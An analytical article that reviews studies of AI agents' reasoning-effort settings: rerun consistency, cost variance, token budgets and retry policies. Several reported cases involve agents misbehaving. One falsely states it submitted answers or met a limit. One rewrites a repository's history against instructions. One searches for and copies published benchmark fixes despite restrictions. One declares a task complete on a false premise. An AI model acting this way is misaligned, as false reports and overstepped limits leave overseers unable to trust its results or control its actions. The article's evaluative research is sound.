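For a task with true success rate p, (2p − 1)² is twice the chance that two runs agree on right or wrong, minus 1. The corrected score is therefore the agreement measure from earlier sections, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It depends on accuracy in the same way, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. At accuracy m, the lowest possible average score is (2m − 1)², which is 0.36 at both 80% and 20% accuracy. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the dashboard, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80, largely because it usually fails.

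The score is also too high when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score zero, but on average it scores 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

### Does consistency really lag behind accuracy?

Princeton's dashboard page *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, while consistency rose by only 0.03.

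Both sets of figures are consistent with three runs of each task rather than the five that the paper describes. If each task was run three times, the number of tasks can be calculated from the averages.

| | Accuracy | Same result in all three runs | Passed all three runs | Failed all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 20 of 26 | 12 or 13 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 21 of 26 | 18 or 19 | 2 or 3 |

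GPT-5.5 passed about six more tasks on every run, but the number of tasks with unanimous results rose by only one because consistent successes replaced consistent failures. An airline would regard that as a large gain in reliability. Pass^3 would reflect the gain, but a score that counts consistent failure as consistency would not.

Higher accuracy explains GPT-5.5's gain in reliability on these 26 tasks. If the intraclass correlation had stayed the same, the higher accuracy alone would have raised outcome consistency to about 0.86. The actual score was slightly lower, by about as much as one task contributes to the score.

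Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement because a capable model is certain to be reliable only if its accuracy is perfect. Their argument holds at the accuracy levels agents have reached. By the formula, an agent with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99% accuracy, however, consistency can't be lower than 0.96, so measuring it separately would add little.

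The dashboard has less evidence about effort settings, and its two GPT-5.2 pages can't show what effect extra effort had. The older page, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives an accuracy of 67.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.538, compared with 0.795 on the other page. The older figures fit five runs and the original formula, with unanimous results on 14 of 26 tasks, and unanimity is harder to reach over five runs than over three. If a task has an 80% success rate, three runs all give the same result 52% of the time, and five runs do so 33% of the time.

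Another problem with the GAIA results was that agents could find the correct answers, for example in copies of the test on the web. An agent that found them on some runs but not others would look inconsistent even if its reasoning didn't vary. The Princeton team discovered the leaks while checking its software and has since blocked the ones it found.

### Building one application 90 times

The strongest evidence that effort makes agents more dependable comes from Mehta (2026), *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*. He had coding agents build the same application from the same detailed specification in 90 runs. The application was a shared board where a team posts, moves and comments on cards, and it updates for everyone in real time.

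A human evaluator checked 14 criteria. Each earned three points if it worked on the first try, two if the agent fixed it after one prompt describing the fault, and one if it stayed broken. A run was perfect on the first try if it scored all 42 points. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had both of the effort settings compared, high and xhigh. It made six runs at each setting under four conditions.

| Condition | Perfect at high | Perfect at xhigh | Median cost, high → xhigh |
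|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $3.06 → $3.33 |
| With a browser-testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $4.34 → $5.59 |
| With a full design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | $4.28 → $5.17 |
| With a short design prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | $4.14 → $4.73 |

Over the first three conditions, perfect runs rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18, at 9% to 29% higher cost. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. The number of corrective prompts fell from 16 to 3. The testing tool raised the cost by 42% at high effort and 68% at xhigh. It didn't improve the functional score because it could only examine the running interface, and most failures came earlier, when the agent installed dependencies or packaged the application to run on a server.

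The result also shows how errors add up over a long task. The published scores imply that the high-effort runs failed 17 of 252 criteria on the first try (6.7%) and the xhigh runs failed 3 (1.2%). If failures on different criteria were independent, those rates would make 38% and 85% of runs perfect, not far from the observed 28% and 89%. Reducing the failure rate per criterion by less than six percentage points was enough to more than triple the number of perfect runs.

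At a success rate of 89%, five builds in a row would all be perfect only about 55% of the time. The two conditions with six perfect runs out of six don't establish a rate near 100% either, since an agent with a true rate of 61% would get that result about one time in twenty. With a single task, nobody can separate consistency from accuracy, because the success rate determines both. Mehta's title refers to reliability, and the gain is real, but it is a gain in the success rate.

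The short design prompt, one paragraph asking for a polished, modern interface, is the main evidence against a general rule because it eliminated the benefit of xhigh effort. Three of the six xhigh runs failed to package the application correctly on the first try, and two had faults in dragging cards between columns. In one run with this prompt, the agent traced a broken drag to a blur effect it had added for visual depth. Higher effort did not make up for the extra parts that can break in a more ambitious interface.

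The packaging failures are harder to attribute to a request for attractive design. Mehta ran the short-prompt condition several weeks after the others, so something else may have changed, such as the package versions the agents installed. The same prompt did not visibly hurt the older Opus 4.6, which had three perfect runs out of six with it and one out of seven without it.

It's also unclear what the higher setting changed. Given only the specification, the model produced a median of 46,000 output tokens at high effort and 45,000 at xhigh, and worked for about nine minutes at both. Mehta infers that the extra deliberation is not simply more text. Some of the difference in this condition could also be luck, since a gap of two perfect runs against six would appear about one time in sixteen if effort had no effect.

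Mehta also notes that the study covers one task and one evaluator, and that he did not randomise the conditions. The direction of the effect is convincing for this application, but its size may not carry over to other work.

He also notes that users have few other controls left. Opus 4.7 accepts only the default temperature, and other companies restrict or discourage changing it on their reasoning models. This loss of control may not matter much, since temperature had little effect in ReasonBENCH.

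### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Higher effort looks less helpful in tests with more tasks. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier evaluation project involving some of the same Princeton researchers, found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its runs. That finding concerns average accuracy in older models and doesn't show which tasks had different results or whether those results would change again on a rerun.

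Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, followed individual tasks from one effort setting to the next. They tested eight recent models on two sets of single questions, AIME 2026 and GPQA, and two sets of agent tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent must fix problems in real software, and the team used a sample of 44 tasks. They ran each agent task once per setting.

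Agents usually solved more tasks at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench, all three GPT-5.6 models solved more tasks at xhigh than at low. Kimi K3 was an exception, scoring 77.5% at low, 80.9% at high and 73.0% at max. On SWE-Bench Pro, some gains came from access to the published fixes rather than from better problem solving. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.4% at low to 77.3% at xhigh, but scored 59.1% at both once the team removed that access.

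At higher effort, models solve some new tasks but fail others they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved 5 new Terminal-Bench tasks and failed 8 it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. On GPQA, with four attempts per question, the model Inkling gained a net 16 questions from low to medium effort, but at medium it failed all four attempts on 5 questions it had answered correctly at low.

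One lost task was to sanitise a code repository. GLM-5.2's lower-effort run passed. Its maximum-effort run did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history, which is hard to undo, and removed a commit that it was supposed to keep.

With one run per setting, losses like these are bound to occur even if higher effort helps on every task. Suppose it raises the success rate on each task from 70% to 80%. The chance that a given task passes at the lower setting and fails at the higher one is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. Over 89 tasks, that gives about 12 losses and 21 gains on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's 8 losses and 5 gains are too close to show that xhigh was worse than high. If the setting made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than half the time.

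### What four runs per task add

To check their single-run results, Sun and colleagues analysed published runs from DeepSWE, Huang and colleagues' test of 113 long programming tasks. Five of the eight models had four runs per task at each of several effort settings. Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one run passed, so a model lost a task only when all four runs at the higher setting failed.

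At each step up in effort, every model still failed some tasks it had solved at the setting below. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh, so its total fell from 90 to 85. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2 and lost 3 over the same step. GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost 8 between high and max. Only GPT-5.6 Luna solved every task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest, and it had solved just five at its lowest.

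Sun and colleagues write that these reversals occur "at rates comparable to chance", so they don't show that higher effort makes any particular task harder for an agent. They don't rule it out either. If a task's success rate stayed at 25%, the agent would solve it at least once in four runs at the lower setting and never in four at the higher one about 22% of the time. If the rate fell from 50% to 25%, that would happen about 30% of the time. Separating those two cases would take far more than four runs per task.

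Losses that arise by chance are still evidence about reliability, because an agent that succeeds every time at the higher setting can't lose a task by bad luck. When all four runs fail on a task that the same model solved with less effort, its success rate on that task at the higher setting is almost certainly well below 100%. Even an agent with a 70% success rate would fail four times in a row less than 1% of the time.

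### How many tasks pass on every run?

Pass^4, the share of tasks an agent solves in all four attempts, would answer the question directly, while pass@4 counts a task as solved if at least one of the four succeeds. Sun and colleagues don't report pass^4, but they do report how often at least one of two attempts passes, which puts some limits on what pass^4 could be.

| Model | Two attempts at low effort | Low, then xhigh | Two attempts at xhigh |
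|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

The second attempt happens only if the first fails, and the figures in brackets are average costs per task.

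At xhigh effort, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 85 of the 113 tasks (75%) at least once in four runs, but two runs included a success only 64.2% of the time. The gap comes from tasks it passed just once or twice in four runs. Two randomly chosen runs have a 50% chance of including a success if the task was passed once, and an 83% chance if it was passed twice. A gap this large requires at least 25 such tasks, so the model can have passed at most about 60 of the 113 tasks (53%) in all four runs. The true number is probably lower because tasks with three successes don't contribute to the gap.

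GPT-5.6 Luna almost never succeeds at low effort, so the chance that at least one of a low and an xhigh attempt passes is roughly its accuracy at xhigh, about 56%. The chance that two xhigh runs both pass is twice that accuracy minus the chance that at least one passes, which gives about 42%.

| GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE | Low effort | xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 2% | about 56% |
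| Both of two runs pass | under 1% | about 42% |
| Two runs agree on pass or fail | about 97% | about 71% |

More effort made Luna far more useful but far less consistent. At low effort, its runs agreed because they all failed. At xhigh effort, two runs gave different results on more than a quarter of tasks. They would have differed on about half if every task had been equally hard, so Luna's successes are concentrated on some tasks, but it is still far from passing the same tasks every time.

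### Retrying after a failed check

A single run at high effort can still fail, so a developer might do better to run the agent at its lowest effort setting first. If an outside check rejects the result, the agent starts again from scratch at the highest setting. Sun and colleagues call this naive laddering.

On Terminal-Bench, this policy raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% with a single run at xhigh to 88.6%, and cut the cost by 17%. For Kimi K3, the rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and the cost fell by 31%. All eight models succeeded more often, although four cost more. The policy could not have done worse than the high-effort run alone, because Sun and colleagues reconstructed it from existing runs and counted a success whenever either the low-effort or the high-effort run had passed.

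The DeepSWE comparison is fairer, because every policy in it gets two attempts. Two attempts at the highest setting succeeded most often for all five models. Laddering, which starts at low effort, lowered the success rate by 3 to 14 percentage points and saved 10% to 38% of the money. It worked best for Sol, where it lowered the success rate by about 3 points and saved 37%. Luna's first attempt at low effort cost so little, and succeeded so rarely, that laddering was little more than one attempt at xhigh.

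Like best-of-n, retrying makes reruns more consistent once the success rate is above one half. If an agent passes a task 60% of the time at low effort and 80% at high effort, and the attempts are independent, laddering (retrying failures at high effort) succeeds 92% of the time. Two runs of laddering then agree on pass or fail 85% of the time, compared with 68% for two single attempts at high effort.

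All of this assumes the check is right. The benchmarks include tests that decide whether a task has passed, but Sun and colleagues point out that many real deployments have nothing comparable. The agent's own verification is a poor substitute. On one Terminal-Bench task about designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the external test rejected it. A system that relied on that report would not have retried the task.

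Retrying also requires that the second attempt can start from the same state as the first. A benchmark restores a clean copy of the files for each run, and a programming team can do the same with version control. An agent that books flights or pays invoices would need its work checked before the action takes effect. For example, it could prepare a payment for software or a person to approve.

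## Does setting a budget give predictable behavior and cost?

A higher effort setting usually raises average token use and cost, but users can't tell from the setting's name by how much. One run can cost several times as much as another run of the same request. In agents, higher effort changes what the model does as well as how long it works. A hard token limit makes the maximum cost predictable, but runs that reach it may end without an answer.

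### How developers build effort settings

Developers use different mechanisms behind the same names. The first two columns follow a summary of published methods by Sun and colleagues.

| Model | How effort works | What the setting controls |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Training teaches the model to follow an effort keyword in its instructions | A tendency to reason more or less |
| Qwen3 | Software interrupts the reasoning at a limit | A maximum length |
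| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialist models, trained with different length penalties, teach the final model | A tendency to reason more or less |
| Kimi K3 | Training penalises runs that exceed a token budget set for each problem | A tendency that varies with the problem |
| Inkling | Reinforcement learning uses a continuous effort value and a cost per token | How much improvement justifies another token |

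Only Qwen3's limit is firm. The other methods train a tendency to use more or fewer tokens, and the actual length still depends on the question. Suppose a method like Inkling's gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.00001 for every token. Another 10,000 tokens then increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. If a model learned this perfectly, the user's setting would determine how much improvement justifies more tokens, but not the length of the answer. The model would stop early on easy or hopeless problems and work for a long time on hard ones it could solve.

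Developers can also use sample answers to teach a model different effort levels. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model that learned three levels this way, with a different marker around the reasoning at each level. Its answers were fairly consistent in length at low and medium effort but varied widely at high effort. Its developers think the model may adjust to the difficulty of the problem when set to high effort.

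Companies with closed models disclose less. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published no detailed account of how effort works in o3 and GPT-5. Sun and colleagues point out that even where developers have disclosed their methods, nothing in the training guarantees that a higher effort setting does at least as well as a lower one on each task.

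Some research methods try to control the length of a model's reasoning. L1, from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to meet a specified length constraint. The s1 method, which adds "Wait" to prolong reasoning, can also cut it short. When the trace reaches a limit, the software inserts the end marker, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. The software counts the tokens, so it can enforce a maximum exactly, while a trained model may miss its target in either direction. *ARISE* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to meet a set budget controllability and lists it separately from accuracy. Controllability is also separate from rerun consistency, since a model could use exactly 4,000 tokens on every rerun and still give different answers.

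### What the names mean in practice

Some budget settings duplicate others. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, lists several examples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high. GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high, so moving it from low to high has no effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat extra-high as high.

Where scores do differ between effort levels, the steps are uneven. In the same test, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 11.8 points from low to medium effort, 2.5 from medium to high and 4.2 from high to extra-high. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest at medium effort.

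The effort level used when a request doesn't specify one also differs between models. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared the providers' documentation with actual responses in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models defaulted to medium effort, and their responses confirmed it. The documented default for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 was high.

Even when the default effort level is high, a model may not reason at all. According to the documentation, Fable 5 always had reasoning available, Sonnet 5 decided whether to reason on each request, and Opus 4.8 left reasoning off unless the customer turned it on. *SciResearch-Eval* reports that the later Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. A customer who upgraded from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level would therefore also have changed the effort level.

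### Requested and actual use

A limit has no effect if the model never reaches it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote and repaired programs that control simulated robots. Sessions with reasoning budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens were indistinguishable. The budget applied to each request separately, and the median turn used about 400 tokens under either budget. Higher limits also added little reasoning in Kraishan's decision problems.

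These two results give little evidence about whether more reasoning would help, since the models hardly reasoned more. Researchers who report only the requested budget could easily conclude that a larger budget doesn't help when the models just didn't use it.

The service between the customer and the model may also ignore or refuse a setting. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, used Gemini 3.8 Flash through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. He planned to compare low effort with high, but the provider rejected the high setting. He then requested minimal effort, but the provider still returned reasoning tokens. *Argo-Bench* includes results for the same model at high effort, so the rejection probably came from the route or the date rather than the model.

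Customers can't always check how much reasoning they received. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) tested Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking budgets of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and noted that the budget does not precisely control how long the reasoning is. Anthropic returned only a summary, so the study could not plot success against the actual length of the reasoning.

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that the reasoning-token counts in API responses were often unreliable. The counts for Claude models covered only the returned text, and those for some other models exceeded the number of tokens in the whole response. Nous Research used total output tokens as its main measure instead.

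### When a run reaches its limit

In *SciResearch-Eval*, agents measure a material's thermal properties by running experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. Each run had a limit of 600,000 input tokens in total. Every turn sends the whole conversation back to the model, so long reasoning counts against the limit repeatedly. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the limit and failed to submit an answer in 33 of 198 runs. In 16 of those runs, its output stated that it had submitted one.

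When the researchers doubled the limit and reran those 33 cases, 22 ended with a submitted answer. The failures therefore came from a token limit that was too low for the effort setting. At xhigh, one level lower, Opus 5.5 stayed within the original limit and did about as well for half the cost. Claude Fable 5.2 also hit the limit in 60 of 66 runs at maximum effort, but it submitted its answer on the final turn every time.

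Under a fixed limit, using more tokens can also lower accuracy. Kassis gave agents 60 bioinformatics problems, with limits of 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes for each. Some agents had a long prompt describing a bioinformatician's working methods, and others had a single generic sentence. The long prompt used tokens on every turn, and agents with it ran out of tokens or time in 88 of 180 runs, compared with 61 of 180 for the others. They succeeded in 46.7% of runs, compared with 56.7% for the others. In the first of three rounds, agents that finished within the limits solved about 88% of the problems with either prompt. This doesn't prove that the prompts were equally good, because the prompt affected which runs finished.

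*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) separately varied whether software enforced a coding agent's token cap and whether the agent knew about it. Enforcement alone cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179 but lowered the success rate by 20 points. Adding a sentence that stated the budget did no better than adding a placebo sentence with no useful content, which raised the success rate by 7.2 points compared with adding no sentence. A running countdown didn't help either. The study tried only one placebo wording, so that sentence may have had its own effect on the agent's behavior.

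Agents with a large budget can also run out of tokens or stop far too early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had up to 5 million tokens to build something that could process a large workload efficiently, and 21 of 60 runs exhausted the budget. Some agents did much better when the researchers stopped enforcing the limit. But one agent concluded that a workload of millions of items contained only 49, answered those, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

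### How much does the same request cost twice?

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent each of 60 competition mathematics problems to three models six times. The number of reasoning tokens varied between runs even though the effort setting stayed the same.

| Model | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Largest ratio between two runs of a problem |
|---|---|---|
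| GPT-5 Mini | 0.38 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.13 | 2.0 |

Chen and colleagues reported an overall average deviation of 0.29. Even a perfect forecast of each problem's average cost would typically miss a single run by about that much. Real forecasts were far worse. A method that looked up the five most similar earlier questions reduced average error by only 23% compared with always guessing the model's mean cost, and prompt length was almost useless as a predictor.

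The total cost of many requests is much easier to predict than the cost of one. For GPT-5.2, the standard deviation of cost across the questions in some tests was more than twice the mean. Suppose it is exactly twice the mean, and that the cost of rerunning a question has a standard deviation of 29% of that question's mean. If the runs are independent, the bill for 1,000 requests would have a standard deviation of about 2% if the same requests are sent again, and about 6% for 1,000 new but similar ones. A company can therefore budget for a month of steady work after a trial.

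A trial run is a better guide to a model's cost than its list price. In 22% of comparisons between two models on the same test, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but its total cost was 22% higher because it used far more reasoning tokens.

Moon's main experiment shows how much a few long runs can affect a small trial. He ran Claude Sonnet 5 on the 30 problems of AIME 2026 five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. The two should have been equivalent because the documented default is high, but calls averaged $0.080 with the explicit setting and $0.070 without it, a difference of about 15% with a 95% interval that excludes zero. Accuracy was nearly the same, with 139 correct answers out of 150 for the explicit setting and 137 for the default.

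The median costs were almost identical, at $0.0417 and $0.0409, so the difference in total cost came from the expensive calls. On problem 11, Sonnet 5 gave cheap wrong answers, costing as little as $0.0006 each, in every call except one. In that call, which used the explicit setting, it solved the problem correctly for $0.39, about a quarter of the difference in total cost. Moon also sent the explicit request before the default one every time, so he could not rule out an effect of order. The result is weak evidence that naming the default level changes anything, but it clearly shows that one effort setting can produce both a quick guess and a long calculation.

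In *ARISE*, Yin and colleagues repeat each measurement three to ten times to handle this kind of variation, with more repeats where accuracy or token use is less stable. This is a sensible way to compare effort settings on a small test.

### What higher effort costs on tasks a model can already solve

Sun and colleagues separated the cost of effort from its benefits by looking at tasks that a model had solved at every effort setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The increases were usually smaller on agent tasks, but varied between models and between tests of the same model.

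| Model, low to xhigh | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5× | 4.5× | 4.2× |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0× | not stated | 5.2× |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not stated | 5.3× | 13.6× |

Luna's DeepSWE figure rests on only four tasks. The low setting was enough for all four, so the extra spending did not raise the success rate. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget the model can leave unused. Users usually can't tell in advance which tasks are easy, and neither could the models. When the models chose their own effort level from a task's description, they did no better overall than random assignment.

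For agents, most of the cost comes from rereading. Suppose the first call sends s tokens and each later call adds t tokens of history. Over n calls, the model then reads

n × s + t × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. Doubling the number of calls roughly doubles the input if the initial prompt dominates, and roughly quadruples it if the history does. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures on SWE-Bench Pro fit this pattern. From low to xhigh, its average number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, or 1.9 times, and its input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task, or 3.5 times.

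This also explains why turning reasoning off can be expensive. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Without reasoning, its input charges were 12 times as high as at low effort, and its total cost was 4.58 times as high.

Average cost usually rises with effort. On DeepSWE, it rose at every step for all five models. The exceptions include DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost less at max effort than at high on a version of SWE-Bench Pro. The size of the increase can also be surprising, as Opus 5.5's figures in *SciResearch-Eval* show.

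| Effort setting | Median output tokens per run | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (default) | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| High | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| Xhigh | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Max | 75,700 | $2.96 |

Output increased by about half from medium to high, then by a factor of nine from high to xhigh. Someone who had measured only the first increase would have badly underestimated the second.

The user's waiting time adds to the cost. Sun and colleagues valued it at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, which raised the cost of a SWE-Bench Pro task for Sol at xhigh from $1.24 to $4.62. Their estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works.

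### A different way of solving the task

Higher effort made GPT-5.6 Sol much more likely to look up the answer in the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, where agents could find the published fix in the project's history. Sol read the fix on 15.9% of 44 tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh.

When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol still tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. On one task in the original version, Sol without reasoning wrote a fix from the problem description in 15 calls, for $0.19. At xhigh it did the same work, then found the official fix, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched exactly. That run took 27 calls and cost $1.00, and both runs passed.

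Raising the effort setting changes the mix of an agent's activities as well as the length of its runs. Longer runs give an agent more chances to search a project's history, which may account for part of the change in how often it does so. When Sun and colleagues had a model label the steps in each run, the share of steps spent on evaluation, such as planning and running checks, changed more than the share for any other activity. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, its average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3, which means much of the extra checking made no difference to the outcome. Anthropic's documentation, which Sun and colleagues cite, describes effort as affecting how much an agent plans and how many tools it calls.

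A developer who tests an agent at low effort may therefore never see behavior that is common at xhigh. This matters most for permissions, because access to a project's history or the internet may seem harmless at a setting where the agent seldom uses it.

The change in strategy can also be useful. Some samples in *SciResearch-Eval* have a physical feature that the simulator leaves out, such as a glued joint. Opus 5.5 identified the missing feature in 35% of runs on these samples at medium effort, 65% at high and 92% at xhigh. It also became more selective about its data. It based its final estimates on a single experiment in 39% of runs at medium effort and 99% at max. In the other medium-effort runs, it pooled results that the simulator could not explain together.
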